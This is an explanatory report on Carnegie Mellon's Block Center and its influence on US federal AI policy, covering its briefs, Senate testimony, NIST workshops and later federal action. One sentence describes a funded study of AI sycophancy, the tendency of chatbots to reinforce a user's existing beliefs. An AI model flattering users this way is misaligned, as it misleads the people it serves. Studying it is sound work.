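# Carnegie Mellon's Block Center and US federal AI policy: briefs, testimony and advisory work

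## The center, its people and its meetings in Washington

The Block Center for Technology and Society is a research center at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Its researchers study how new technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI), affect work, the economy and public policy. Faculty connected with the center have also tried to influence how the US government regulates, buys and uses AI by publishing policy briefs, meeting members of Congress and testifying in the Senate. One of them, Ramayya Krishnan, who directed the center until 2025, has served on a federal committee that advises the president on AI.

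### Money, size and people

The center is part of Heinz College, Carnegie Mellon's school of information systems and public policy, and dates its founding to 2019. According to the university's *For the Common Good*, the lead gift of $15 million to start the center came in 2018 from Keith Block, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and his wife Suzanne Kelley, an executive at the software company Oracle. Although its lead donors were software executives, some of the center's proposals would put new duties on software companies. Block holds two degrees from Carnegie Mellon and sat on its Board of Trustees when the university announced the gift in *Carnegie Mellon Launches Block Center to Examine Societal Impact of Emerging Technologies*.

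The Block Center's mission, according to its *About Us* page, is to study the economic and political effects of new technologies, develop policies that spread the benefits more widely, and promote uses of technology that meet social needs. It focuses mostly on the future of work and the responsible use of AI. The center also gives seed grants to Carnegie Mellon faculty. *Block Announces 2026-2027 Seed Fund Projects and Fellows* describes six projects. One team will run experiments with about 1,500 participants on AI sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to reinforce what a user already believes. Another will work with Pennsylvania communities on model ordinances for data centers and other AI infrastructure.

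The Block Center has a small staff. Its *Our People* page lists six staff members, including two postdoctoral researchers and a student fellow, along with six advisors and 115 affiliates at Carnegie Mellon and partner universities. The professors who go to Washington have their own departments and research, and the center is only one of their affiliations, so it can be hard to tell the center's views from theirs.

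Much of the center's policy work in 2023 came out of its Responsible AI Initiative, a university-wide program that the center runs with support from the School of Computer Science. The regional technology news site Technical.ly reported at the launch that the initiative would bring together experts in computer science, engineering, public policy and business. Its goals included education, outside partnerships and turning research into policy. Its staff and faculty also teach "AI 101" sessions for labor unions, journalists and government representatives. On its *Responsible AI* page, the center credits the initiative with significant influence on policy, but this is its own assessment and needs checking against particular proposals and their outcomes.

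Five professors did most of the work with federal officials:

- Ramayya Krishnan, a professor of management science and information systems, was the center's founding faculty director and in 2023 was also dean of Heinz College.
- Rayid Ghani, who holds a joint post in machine learning and public policy, was a co-lead of the Responsible AI Initiative in 2023.
- Hoda Heidari, another co-lead in 2023, works on ethics and computing.
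- Jodi Forlizzi, a professor of computer science and human-computer interaction and also a co-lead in 2023, has briefed senators on AI in the workplace.
- Tom Mitchell, a professor of machine learning, belonged to the center's Technology and Ethics leadership team in 2023 and is now one of its advisors.

### How a university center reaches federal policy

A university center can put its ideas before federal officials in several ways, which differ in whose views they represent. The most straightforward is the policy brief, a short paper of recommendations. When the Block Center publishes one under its own name with a list of authors, readers can fairly treat the contents as those authors' position and, more loosely, the center's. It has issued several, including a brief on AI accountability in January 2023 and a memorandum for the administration and Congress that took office in 2025.

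A private briefing leaves much less of a record. Faculty present research to lawmakers or their staff and answer questions. They may well represent the center, but nobody has to keep a transcript, so outsiders depend on what the participants choose to publish.

Testimony is more formal. A congressional committee invites a witness, who submits a written statement and answers questions on the record. Professors who testify normally speak for themselves, even though the witness list names their university. Krishnan and Ghani each testified before the Senate in September 2023. Their proposals there count as the center's position only where the center also published them.

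Seats on federal advisory committees also go to individuals. A committee's report states what its members agreed on, so one member's own view can be stronger or weaker. The last route is public comment, in which a federal agency publishes a draft rule or a set of questions, anyone may reply in writing, and the agency usually posts the replies. A reply may come from one professor, the center or the whole university, and the signature shows which.

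### NIST and its framework

The center has worked closely with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. NIST does not regulate AI companies. Its main contribution to AI policy has been the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to finding, measuring and reducing the risks of an AI system, released on 26 January 2023. Organizations of any size or sector can adapt it to their own uses, as the law firm Eversheds Sutherland explained in *New NIST AI framework offers guidance on risk management and governance*. The framework is voluntary, and much of the later debate about it is over whether the government should require its use, and by whom.

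The framework sorts the work into four functions. Govern covers the rules and responsibilities an organization sets for the whole life of a system. Map means establishing what the system is for, where people will use it and what could go wrong. Measure means testing how serious those risks are, using numbers where possible and other evidence where not. Manage means deciding which risks to deal with first, then dealing with them.

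*Operationalizing the NIST AI RMF Framework*, a Block Center white paper from November 2023, includes the case of a hotel that uses AI to assign rooms to its housekeepers. Such software takes account of guests' requests for early or late cleaning, but it may ignore the housekeepers' safety and seniority. A hotel following the framework would map that risk, measure how badly it affects the staff, and put a plan in place to manage it. The housekeepers also complained that the software did not respect their experience as a human manager would. A hotel that only checks whether rooms are cleaned on time could easily miss this kind of risk.

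The white paper includes Block Center faculty among the outside partners who helped develop the framework, and a NIST agenda for one of the drafting workshops has Ghani on the panel about the Map function. Many companies, trade associations and research groups took part in the same process, so Ghani's place on the panel shows that he participated but not that he helped write the framework.

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which is separate from NIST's framework, is a federal program that gives researchers computing power and data. It is meant to help academics build large AI models and study them independently, which is hard because most universities cannot afford the computing power these models need. The National Science Foundation started the program as a pilot in January 2024, with contributions from other agencies and companies.

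### The workshop of July 2023

Six months after NIST released the framework, the agency and the Block Center held a two-day workshop at Carnegie Mellon on how organizations could use it. Officials and company representatives attended. Ghani, Forlizzi and Heidari were among the organizers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU and NIST Team To Manage AI Risk*. The speakers included Elham Tabassi, chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, and Martial Hebert, dean of the School of Computer Science.

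The first day covered cases from finance, labor, health care, local government and nonprofit work. The most detailed case in the white paper comes from Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. The county's Department of Human Services had about 800 beds for nearly 1,000 homeless people, and it used an AI tool to help decide who got one. An earlier version relied on self-reported information and an outdated data system that employees struggled to use. In 2020 the department began replacing it with a model that outside evaluators reviewed for fairness, while keeping human staff involved in the process.

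Some cities use AI to monitor the condition of their roads and decide which to repair first. City employees noticed that one such tool tended to favor streets in the wealthiest neighborhoods, and its developers would not share their code. Participants also discussed vendors that trim police body-camera footage to save storage space. An AI system doing this might cut events that should be kept. Banks wanted to estimate the creditworthiness of people with little access to banking, but they hold little reliable data about these people.

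These cases make the framework easier to understand, but they are weak evidence that it works. Allegheny County began its new approach about three years before the framework existed. The white paper describes what the framework could do for the hotels, banks and cities, but it includes no results from an organization that had tried it.

The road-repair case explains why government purchasing became one of the workshop's four main themes. A city that buys a finished product often cannot inspect the model inside it, and has little leverage over the seller once it has signed the contract. The white paper proposes that agencies at every level of government use their contracts to require vendors to demonstrate their risk management before selling to them. This would make a voluntary framework a condition of doing business with the government without a new law binding every company, but it would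 reach only vendors that want public contracts. The white paper offers the vetting process of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, as a possible template. However, its link leads to the unit's program for approving drones, which is a rather different job from checking an AI model for bias.

The other themes were evaluating AI systems in the social setting where people use them, involving the people those systems affect, and training. Some of the methods presented were simple, such as comic strips that community members used to comment on the stages of an AI system's development, and a card exercise for discussing fairness and accountability.

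The workshop left a better public record than most meetings of its kind. Forlizzi, Ghani, Heidari and three co-authors wrote the white paper in coordination with NIST. The paper is a synthesis, but it does not attribute views to particular participants, and the only organization it names in its cases is Allegheny County. The center also promised seed money to faculty teams with research ideas from the two-day workshop.

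### The Capitol Hill roundtable of September 2023

On 27 September 2023 Krishnan, Ghani, Heidari and Mitchell met on Capitol Hill with two groups of House members: the AI Working Group of the New Democrat Coalition, an association of centrist Democrats, and the bipartisan Problem Solvers Caucus. Representative Susie Lee, a Nevada Democrat with two degrees from Carnegie Mellon, arranged the meetings. She was whip of the first group and vice-chair of the second.

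In *CMU Artificial Intelligence Experts Brief Policymakers*, the public account of the day, Carnegie Mellon University reports that the four professors presented the center's latest research and tools, discussed how AI could be more inclusive and improve people's lives, and answered questions. Lee praised the meetings for bringing Democrats and Republicans together to listen to experts. The university names no other member who attended and reports no specific proposal, question or commitment. Groups like these cannot pass or amend bills, though their members can. The roundtable shows that the center had access to lawmakers of both parties when Congress was paying close attention to AI, but not whether anyone there changed their mind.

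The roundtable took place in the same month as the two Senate hearings. On the day of the roundtable, the engineering professor Jon Cagan also moderated a briefing on AI and the technical workforce in a Senate office building. Two engineering societies and the Senate AI Caucus, not the Block Center, organized the briefing. The center lists an April 2024 conference on evaluating generative AI at Georgetown University's law school among its AI news, but the sponsor was a separate Carnegie Mellon program, the K&L Gates Initiative in Ethics and Computational Technologies.

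### New directors and the events of 2025 and 2026

Krishnan stepped down as faculty director in July 2025, after more than five years. Carnegie Mellon named Kirsten Martin, the dean of Heinz College and a specialist in technology ethics, as interim director. Krishnan planned to keep working with several of the center's projects and with AIMSEC, a research center on AI measurement that the university runs jointly with NIST.

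The center's director is Michael Luca, an economist who studies the design of online information environments. Crow (2026) introduced him as the new director in *Tech policy is at a crossroads* on 28 September 2026. Luca told Crow that, whichever path policymakers take, society needs a clearer view of what a policy does once it is in force, and that he hopes the center can provide it. That role is closer to evaluating rules than to drafting them. Steve Wray, whose appointment as executive director the university announced in *Steve Wray Named Executive Director for CMU's Block Center*, is no longer on the staff list. Krishnan, Ghani and Heidari are not on the staff or advisor lists, though any of them may be among the 115 affiliates.

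The center's pages for 2025 and 2026 show few meetings with federal officials, and none quite like the 2023 roundtable. The clearest contact with a serving member of Congress is a public conversation with Representative Chris Deluzio, a Pennsylvania Democrat, and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division. The event, for students and other guests, covered competition, consumer protection and the power of technology companies. The Block Center's *Block hosts Congressman Deluzio for Conversation on Technology and Influence* gives no date for it, but Martin moderated it as dean.

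The center's main policy activity in this period has been a new series of Tech Policy Forums. The first, on privacy, took place in March 2026, judging by the date in Captain Compliance's *Privacy Regulation in the Age of AI*. In its summary of the discussions, the Block Center rejected the current American approach, which lets a company use personal data largely as it likes once the user has clicked to agree. The center argued that this consent means little because few people read the terms. It recommended limits on data collection that users cannot waive, and a legal duty on large platforms and AI developers to act in their users' best interests. For AI systems that rely on personal data, it called for impact assessments and limits on what the systems may decide without the user's oversight.

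These proposals are broader than anything in the NIST white paper and would need legislation. They also came from a fairly narrow group, since all the panelists held university posts and none was a serving federal official or company representative. A business that depends on personal data would presumably have raised concerns about the cost.

The second forum met in Washington on 29 September 2026, the day after Crow's article appeared. It covered recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which posts, videos or products a person sees first. The program in the Block Center's *Tech Policy Forum* (2026) had panels on political discourse, competition between platforms, and young users. The panel on political discourse consisted of researchers from the University of Michigan, Johns Hopkins and the University of Pennsylvania. The center had announced a meeting of researchers and policymakers,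 but its later account mentions academics from computer science, economics, law, management and public policy, and no policymakers.

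## The written briefs of 2023 and 2025

The Block Center made its main written proposals to the federal government in two documents. A five-page brief from January 2023 covers only how to hold companies responsible for the harm their AI systems cause. A longer memorandum from the 2025 transition covers topics ranging from automated laboratories to electricity for data centers. Krishnan and Sarah Fox, a researcher in human-computer interaction, were the only professors who worked on both. The documents take different positions on who should pay when AI causes harm.

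### The accountability brief of January 2023

Carnegie Mellon's *Toward AI Accountability* (2023) has 14 authors from the Responsible AI Initiative and the Block Center, including Krishnan, Ghani, Heidari and Forlizzi. They published it in the same month as NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and took their definition of AI from a draft of that framework. They wanted the government to go beyond voluntary measures, because companies left to regulate themselves tend to address harms only after they happen.

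The authors found the same weakness in existing law. It covers AI one domain at a time, reacts to harm instead of preventing it, and judges outcomes without enough attention to how a company built its system. A law against hiring discrimination, for example, forbids a result but offers little guidance on designing software that screens applicants. The authors argued that some organizations had exploited this lack of clear rules.

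They also described a "many hands" problem and concluded that regulators should examine the whole system in use, including the people and procedures around the model. If screening software rejects a well-qualified applicant, the fault may lie with whoever collected the data, whoever built the statistical model, the employer that bought the software for a job it didn't suit, or the recruiters who relied on its scores. Each can blame the others. Machine learning makes this worse because even the developers may struggle to explain why a model made a particular error.

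They recommend that the government fund research on ways to involve affected people in choosing a system's objective, before any code is written, and later in developing the model and evaluating the results. Regulators would then check both the development process and the finished product, ideally through separate evaluations, because a product built on poor data can pass a test and a careful process can still produce a bad product.

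Before deploying an AI system, an organization would have to complete an impact assessment, a written analysis of whom the system might harm and how. Federal agencies would share standards and templates for these assessments. The authors cited the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as a precedent, but that law requires assessments only for risky uses of personal data. The American proposal has no such limit, so read literally, it would cover spam filters as well as systems that help set bail.

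Audits would be mandatory only above a certain level of risk. Companies would have to produce reliable evidence about their systems, and regulators would keep trade secrets and sensitive data confidential. The government could also publish regular ratings of how well companies comply with federal guidelines. The audits could stay confidential if only the ratings were published, but outsiders would then have no way to check the ratings.

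All this requires experts, and agencies struggle to hire them at government salaries. Carnegie Mellon University's authors suggested requiring recipients of some federal research grants to spend a limited amount of time helping agencies develop and enforce AI rules. They also wanted money to train auditors, and urged NIST and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to use special hiring programs such as the US Digital Corps.

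The brief does not set the risk threshold for audits, estimate their cost or identify a law that would authorize them. It names the FTC as an agency that would implement AI rules, but does not address whether the FTC could order audits under its existing powers.

### The transition memorandum

The later memorandum, the Block Center's *The United States Government’s Role in Harnessing Technology for Future Prosperity*, is undated, but it addresses an incoming administration and cites a paper from November 2024. Eight professors contributed, including Krishnan and Mitchell but not Ghani, Heidari or Forlizzi. Its six parts put much more weight on economic growth and American leadership than the 2023 brief does.

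In the part on science, the contributors called for more investment in NAIRR and for specialized resources such as laboratories that researchers can operate over the internet. They also proposed common standards for experimental data and a website for each field where scientists could share datasets as programmers share code on GitHub. Grants would go to teams drawn from many institutions, because they expected the largest gains to come from combining data.

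In health care, the government would fund health systems that use AI to improve access and reduce administrative work, aiming to halve deaths from preventable or treatable conditions. The executive summary sets a higher goal of eliminating those deaths. Neither goal comes with an estimate of how many deaths AI could prevent. A more concrete proposal is federated learning, in which several hospitals train a shared model without pooling patient records.

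For education, the center recommended guidelines for different age groups, better access in poorer areas and stronger privacy rules. It also proposed an Office for AI in Higher Education to monitor privacy and ethics at universities, but the memorandum does not say which department would run the office or what powers it would have.

The center wrote the energy part with Carnegie Mellon's Scott Institute for Energy Innovation. The two propose requiring technology companies to report emissions based on where their data centers draw power. Companies can now claim carbon neutrality by buying renewable energy certificates for clean electricity that may be generated elsewhere. The energy part also supports nuclear power and a modernized electricity grid.

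### Testing, certification and logs

"Safe and Responsible AI" is the part closest to the 2023 brief. Each sector would have its own standards for testing AI, because a good test for a medical system is of little use for a policing system. Evaluation would be mandatory for high-stakes applications and would depend on the level of risk for others. Agencies would rate models on fairness, robustness, security and compliance with ethical standards.

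High-stakes systems would also need certification, frequent checks and real-time monitoring, while lower-risk systems would need only periodic evaluation. The Block Center's example of a lower-risk system is a recommendation engine, but the center's September 2026 forum examined the effects of such software on politics and young users. A system's risk may therefore be harder to classify than the memorandum implies.

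The center proposed tiers of transparency for users, regulators and auditors. The memorandum does not define the tiers, but a patient might learn only that AI contributed to a diagnosis, while an auditor could inspect the test data. The center also proposed that developers build in logs of interactions and decisions. A hospital's log could show that the software recommended one drug and the doctor prescribed another, which would help investigators work out what went wrong. The log would also contain sensitive medical information, and the center did not say how long to keep it or who could read it.

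The center gave NIST and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as examples of regulators that could evaluate AI across industries, but both are weak choices. NIST would need new legal powers to make anyone submit to its tests. The bureau's authority covers consumer finance, so it could not certify hospital software or police tools.

Regulators can make evaluation mandatory and still follow the health care part's call for "non-prescriptive" regulation that can adapt as technology changes, if they set the level of safety and accuracy a system must reach and let the developer decide how to reach it. The health care part also calls for rigorous standards, evaluation on diverse populations and continuing monitoring, so it does not oppose mandatory tests.

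Developers often update AI models after approval, so a certificate for last year's version may mean little. Requiring a new certificate after every update would be slow and expensive, but letting developers decide which updates matter would weaken the system. The memorandum calls for plans to handle such changes but does not specify when a system would need recertification. It also omits the Food and Drug Administration, which already reviews many medical devices that use AI.

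### A GI Bill for AI

The workforce part builds on a 2024 National Academies report on AI and work, whose committee Mitchell co-chaired. According to that report, AI will probably raise productivity considerably, and people who focus narrowly on lost jobs could overlook new kinds of work. The memorandum still predicts that some workers will lose their jobs and others will need new skills.

Its best-known comparison is with the GI Bill, the 1944 law that paid for the education of returning Second World War veterans. The AI version would help people learn to use AI tools without leaving their jobs. Companies that train their employees would receive subsidies or tax breaks, and low-income workers could get extra help or free courses. The center cited a program in Singapore that supports short online qualifications and Germany's system of combining classroom education with on-the-job training.

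The comparison is rather loose, because the original GI Bill gave individuals a legal right to specific benefits, while much of the money here would go to employers and course providers. The memorandum does not specify who would qualify, how much they would receive or for how long. Employers might also collect subsidies for training they would have provided anyway.

The Block Center also wanted better information about AI's effect on jobs. LinkedIn, Indeed and the payroll company ADP have current data on résumés, vacancies and pay, while federal agencies have slower but more carefully collected statistics. It proposed that the White House bring together companies, workers, educational institutions and all levels of government to discuss how to combine these sources. The discussion would be only a first step, since companies may not want to share commercially valuable data and workers may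 not want their employers' records about them shared.

A separate White House task force would design a program to help workers move into new jobs. The memorandum says displaced workers need income support as well as training, but it assigns the task force only the training. Someone without a salary may not be able to afford months of study, even if the course is free.

None of the six parts includes a cost estimate. The center named agencies to fund scientific research and one law, the ADVANCE Act, to support nuclear power. It named no law or responsible agency for the GI Bill, certification or liability proposals.

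### Two approaches to liability

The 2023 brief would limit liability to harm from the use the AI developer intended. The memorandum would divide responsibility among the developer, the deployer (the organization that puts the system to use) and the user, based on how much control each had.

Suppose a company sells software to summarize medical records, and a hospital uses it to decide which patients see a doctor first. A patient dies while waiting. Under the 2023 proposal, the developer would owe nothing, because it never intended the software for that purpose. Under the memorandum's approach, the hospital would probably bear most of the responsibility, because it chose to use the software that way. The developer might still bear some if it ran the software on its own servers and could see how the hospital was using it.

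The 2023 rule is easier to apply, and would encourage developers to state clearly what their products are for. But it would also let them avoid liability for easily predictable misuse by describing a product's purpose very narrowly. The brief also leaves unclear whether the hospital would be liable, which is odd given how concerned it is with responsibility shared among many parties.

Dividing liability by control fits the many-hands argument better, but control is hard to measure. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have little control after release. A strict version of the rule could therefore excuse them even if the model was defective from the start. The Block Center did not say how to calculate each party's share, or whether an injured person could recover the full amount from any one party. It asked for guidelines that settle whether the clinician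 or the developer is responsible for medical errors, but did not suggest an answer. State law governs most such cases, so a national rule would probably require an act of Congress.

### The Toner-Rodgers citation

Some of the memorandum's evidence is unreliable. It twice cites a 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), about an AI tool at a company with more than 1,000 researchers. The paper claimed that teams with the tool discovered 44% more materials, but MIT says the data cannot be trusted, The Decoder reported in *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*.

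MIT disowned the paper on 16 May 2025, saying in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. The university had asked the preprint server to mark the paper as withdrawn. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who are thanked in a footnote to the paper, said that nobody should rely on its findings in academic or public discussion.

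The Block Center's first citation supports the statement that AI might greatly speed up research in many fields. There is other evidence for this possibility, including AlphaFold, the protein-structure system that the memorandum also mentions. But the Toner-Rodgers paper was the only study of AI in a working research organization that the science part cited. The science part's other citation is to work by Mitchell, which is missing from the reference list.

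The second citation is a more serious problem. It supports a claim that "rigorous studies" had begun to show how AI can dramatically raise productivity and change how people work, learn and innovate. The other study cited there, a published experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, still supports the claim about productivity, at least for the writing tasks they tested, but it does not show that AI increases innovation. The memorandum predates MIT's announcement, so its contributors could not have known about the university's findings. None of the specific recommendations depends on the 44% figure, though the case for spending heavily on AI-driven science is weaker without it.

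### Later written submissions

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what its planned AI Action Plan should contain. The Block Center does not appear to have replied under its own name, but many of its ideas are in the *Response to the Request for Information* (2025), which Carnegie Mellon University submitted on 15 March. The response includes the GI Bill for AI, the skills task force, more investment in NAIRR and liability based on each party's "proportional level of control". Some passages are nearly identical to ones in the memorandum, although the response never mentions the center.

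The memorandum called for energy reports to emphasize emissions by location, while the university's response emphasizes costs by location. The response still lists carbon emissions among the things to measure, but less prominently. The change in wording would have suited an administration hostile to climate policy, but the university gave no reason for it.

Ghani contributed to a separate reply from the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents university departments and other computing research organizations. Aiken, Allen and colleagues submitted *CRA’s Response to the Request for Information* (2025) the day before Carnegie Mellon submitted its reply. Ghani was one of more than a dozen authors from different institutions, so the reply represents the association, not the Block Center.

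The Block Center's list of its affiliates' work, *Public Policy Reports*, has no later brief for federal officials. Its early 2025 entries include the International AI Safety Report, to which Heidari contributed, and a report on AI and copyright. The safety report assesses evidence without recommending policies. The privacy recommendations from the center's 2026 forum are the closest thing to a successor to the memorandum.

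### The AI Action Plan and later federal action

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan is closest to the memorandum in its proposals on science. It supports automated laboratories, standards for scientific data and a lasting organization to run NAIRR. It also calls for national AI standards in fields such as health care and agriculture, and for research on how to evaluate AI.

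The two differ sharply on regulation. The plan would have federal agencies evaluate the AI systems they use, and suggests that regulators explore evaluation when applying existing law. It does not require private companies to have high-stakes systems tested or certified. No section covers liability for AI harms, and the plan orders a review of FTC investigations to ensure that their theories of liability do not "unduly burden AI innovation". It also directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework.

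The similarities do not show that the center influenced the plan, because many organizations asked for the same things. The federal computing research office, NITRD, posted 10,068 responses to the request for comments. IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis by a privacy professionals' association, names Carnegie Mellon as one of many groups that wanted more AI education.

Federal testing of AI has since grown, but it remains largely voluntary. In June 2025, the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center's duties include testing advanced models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to the House Science Committee (2026). Testing for these risks is different from checking whether a hospital's software works equally well for all its patients.

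In July 2026 NIST started a program to compare AI models on data it keeps for the purpose (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). The first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*, 2026). Testing by subject is somewhat like the memorandum's standards for each sector, but it does not amount to certification.

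The White House also finished a framework in August 2026 for testing the most powerful models. It follows an order that asks companies to let the government preview such models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Participation is voluntary, and the White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The memorandum also called for independent evaluators. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's testing center, by then renamed again, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

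NAIRR has moved closer to what the Block Center requested. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but the National Science Foundation (NSF) is making the program permanent, according to Government Executive (2026). In September, NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations center for the program (Bruch, 2026). The operations center will coordinate the organizations that supply computing power and data, and run the program's website, according to NSF. The award averages $7 million a year and pays for running the program, so it is not enough evidence that researchers will get much more computing power.

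On jobs, the plan has no equivalent of the GI Bill for AI. It relies mainly on existing training funds and on tax guidance that would let employers pay for AI courses without adding to workers' taxable income. The administration has also promoted apprenticeships, which the memorandum recommended too.

The closest match is on workforce data. The plan called for a research hub at the Labor Department, whose *AI Workforce Hub* now lists 41 founding partners that have promised to share data or insights. LinkedIn and Indeed are among them, but ADP is not. Acting labor secretary Keith Sonderling told Axios in August 2026 that the government lacked the data it needed and that the findings would be public (*Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data*, 2026). The Block Center wanted workers involved from the start, but the partners are mostly companies and include no labor union.

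Some members of Congress want to go beyond voluntary agreements. In July 2026, a bipartisan pair of senators was pressing for better data, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). AGORA's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025) summarizes a 2025 bill that would improve federal forecasts of AI's effect on employment and require disclosure of AI-related layoffs. The bill had not become law by February 2026.

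## Testimony to Congress

On 12 September 2023, eight months after the accountability brief, Krishnan testified at a hearing on transparency in AI before the Senate subcommittee on consumer protection, product safety and data security. He asked the senators to write several of the brief's ideas into law. He referred them to the brief but testified in his own capacity.

Three other witnesses testified. Victoria Espinel heads BSA, an association of business software companies. Rob Strayer was head of policy at the Information Technology Industry Council, a technology trade association. Sam Gregory runs the human rights group WITNESS, which works on deepfakes. The hearing record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists Salesforce and Oracle among BSA's members. The Block Center's lead donors worked at those two companies.

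Krishnan (2023), in *Testimony before the Subcommittee on Consumer Protection, Product Safety and Data Security*, criticized the leading AI vendors for refusing to disclose what data they had trained their models on or how they had tried to prevent harmful answers. Hospitals, recruiters and courts were nonetheless considering AI for important decisions. He asked Congress for rules on how federal agencies manage AI risks, labels on AI-made content, outside audits of high-stakes systems and a national team to respond when AI fails.

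### Making agencies use the NIST framework

Federal agencies would have to use the AI Risk Management Framework whenever they design, develop, buy, use or manage an AI system. For example, an agency buying software to screen benefit claims would need evidence from the vendor about which claimants the software might wrongly reject. The rule would therefore also affect companies that want federal contracts, as would the purchasing proposal from the July 2023 workshop.

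This was the least controversial of Krishnan's requests. Senator Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, told the hearing that he had written an amendment to the annual defense bill with the same aim. Espinel supported using the framework in government and in procurement. *Written Testimony of Rob Strayer* (2023) noted that ITI had already encouraged the administration to explore putting it into federal contracts. There was also a precedent in NIST's similar cybersecurity framework, which agencies have had to use since 2017.

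The framework sets out a process but no standard that a system must meet, so an agency could formally complete every step and still buy a poor system. In his written answers to the Senate Commerce Committee, Krishnan pointed to the framework's "profiles", which adapt it to a particular use and can set an acceptable level of risk. The requirement would add little except paperwork unless the profile for benefit claims were strict.

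In November 2023, Moran and Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a separate bill to require the framework, but that Congress ended without passing it. Under its own rules, the White House budget office has since told agencies to test high-impact AI systems and assess their effects before using them.

### Labels on AI-made content

Krishnan wanted Congress to require every AI model that produces content, open source or closed, to label that content. The label would combine a watermark (a hidden pattern that software can find) with a provenance record showing where the content came from. Developers would also have to supply a tool that detects the label. Several companies were already working on a shared provenance standard through the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).

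Labels would help both AI developers and people trying to recognize deepfakes. Developers train models on text and images from the internet, and a growing share of that material comes from other models. Krishnan warned that this could affect how well new models perform, so developers need a way to tell AI-generated content from human-made content.

Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the full committee, described a scammer who used AI to clone a daughter's voice, then called her family in Washington State and demanded $10,000. Krishnan later wrote that audio watermarks could reduce this kind of fraud. In this case, a watermark would have helped only if the scammer had used software that adds one, the watermark had survived the phone line, and the family's phone had checked for it. A law covering only AI developers would address the first condition.

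Krishnan told the senators that labeling AI-written text "remains a challenge" and needed more research. Software can hide a pattern in a photograph by slightly altering some of its millions of pixels, but a short email offers far fewer places to hide one. Google has since developed a text watermark that slightly shifts a model's choice of words, but thorough rewriting or translation can make it much harder to detect. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires labels for AI-made images, video and audio, but not text.

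Open-source models are another weak point, because users can change the code. Senator John Hickenlooper, the Colorado Democrat who chaired the hearing, cited a case in which changing one line of code had removed the watermarks from images. Krishnan conceded in his written answers that some open-source models would never comply, but added that voluntary adoption by all the major developers would be a big step forward. At the hearing he had gone much further and asked for a legal requirement.

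Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, asked how often the best existing tools mistake authentic images for AI-made ones. Krishnan gave no error rate, but replied that detection without labels was constantly improving and listed four papers. His proposal relied mainly on finding watermarks, which is easier than guessing from an image's appearance. Cruz's question was still fair, because senators deciding whether to require a detection tool need to know how often it would be wrong.

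Gregory supported provenance standards but worried about how people would interpret them. A citizen journalist might avoid such tools for safety reasons, while a state television channel could attach a perfect provenance record to a misleading report, and viewers might then trust the channel over the journalist. He also wanted the records to show how content was made without revealing who made it. Krishnan's request to Congress included no such privacy rule.

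### Data labels and outside audits

For high-stakes applications, Krishnan proposed two documents. The first would be a standard description of a model's training data, which he compared to a nutrition label. Developers would state where the data came from, what rights they had to use it and how they had checked it for bias. They would also have to let data owners opt out, even after collecting their data. An independent auditor could verify the description, as accountants do with a company's financial statements.

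The second document, a model validation report, would describe how well the finished system works. NIST would write standards for fields such as health care, recruiting and criminal justice, and an auditor would use them to test each system before deployment. Krishnan compared this to Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods for safety.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks applicants for nursing jobs, and trained it on 200,000 old applications from a group of hospitals. Its data label would list the hospitals and the permission they gave. The auditor would check the contracts and, for example, whether the data included enough older applicants, then run the software on test applications. The validation report might show that it ranks most nurses reliably but does badly with those returning from a career break. A hospital that read the report could still buy the software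 and have a recruiter read those applications instead.

It is less clear how the data label would work for general-purpose models, because the developer of a chatbot cannot know whether a hospital will build a hiring tool on top of it. Krishnan did not choose between applying the labeling duty to every model that might have a high-stakes use and applying it only once somebody has chosen such a use. The first option would cover nearly all large models. Under the second, the developer may have to reconstruct records of data it collected years earlier.

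Espinel came closest to agreeing with him. She urged the Senate Commerce Committee not to wait, and wanted a law requiring companies that develop or use high-risk AI to assess its impact every year, run risk management programs, and publicly certify that they had met the requirements. But the companies' own employees would carry out the assessments. In reply to a question from Cruz, Espinel argued that internal teams can consider information that a company could not easily give outsiders without exposing trade secrets or private data.

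Under Espinel's plan, the nursing software's vendor would decide for itself whether the problem with career breaks was serious, and the hospital might see only a certificate. Krishnan's auditor would have less reason to play the problem down. But Krishnan did not say who would hire the auditors, and an auditor whom the vendor chooses and pays may want to keep the vendor happy.

Strayer was more skeptical of new legislation. He wanted Congress to act only where laws are missing or inadequate, and listed several that already apply to AI, including the Civil Rights Act's ban on employment discrimination. He also recalled ITI's objections to an earlier privacy bill that would have required evaluations and impact assessments of algorithms. ITI considered those requirements premature and thought they could have covered all algorithms, including many unrelated to AI.

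Krishnan's plan avoids some of these problems because it covers only high-stakes applications and has NIST write standards. The argument from existing law is also weaker than it looks, because a nurse who wants to sue over discrimination first has to find out that software ranked her low and why. An audit before deployment could catch the fault without a lawsuit.

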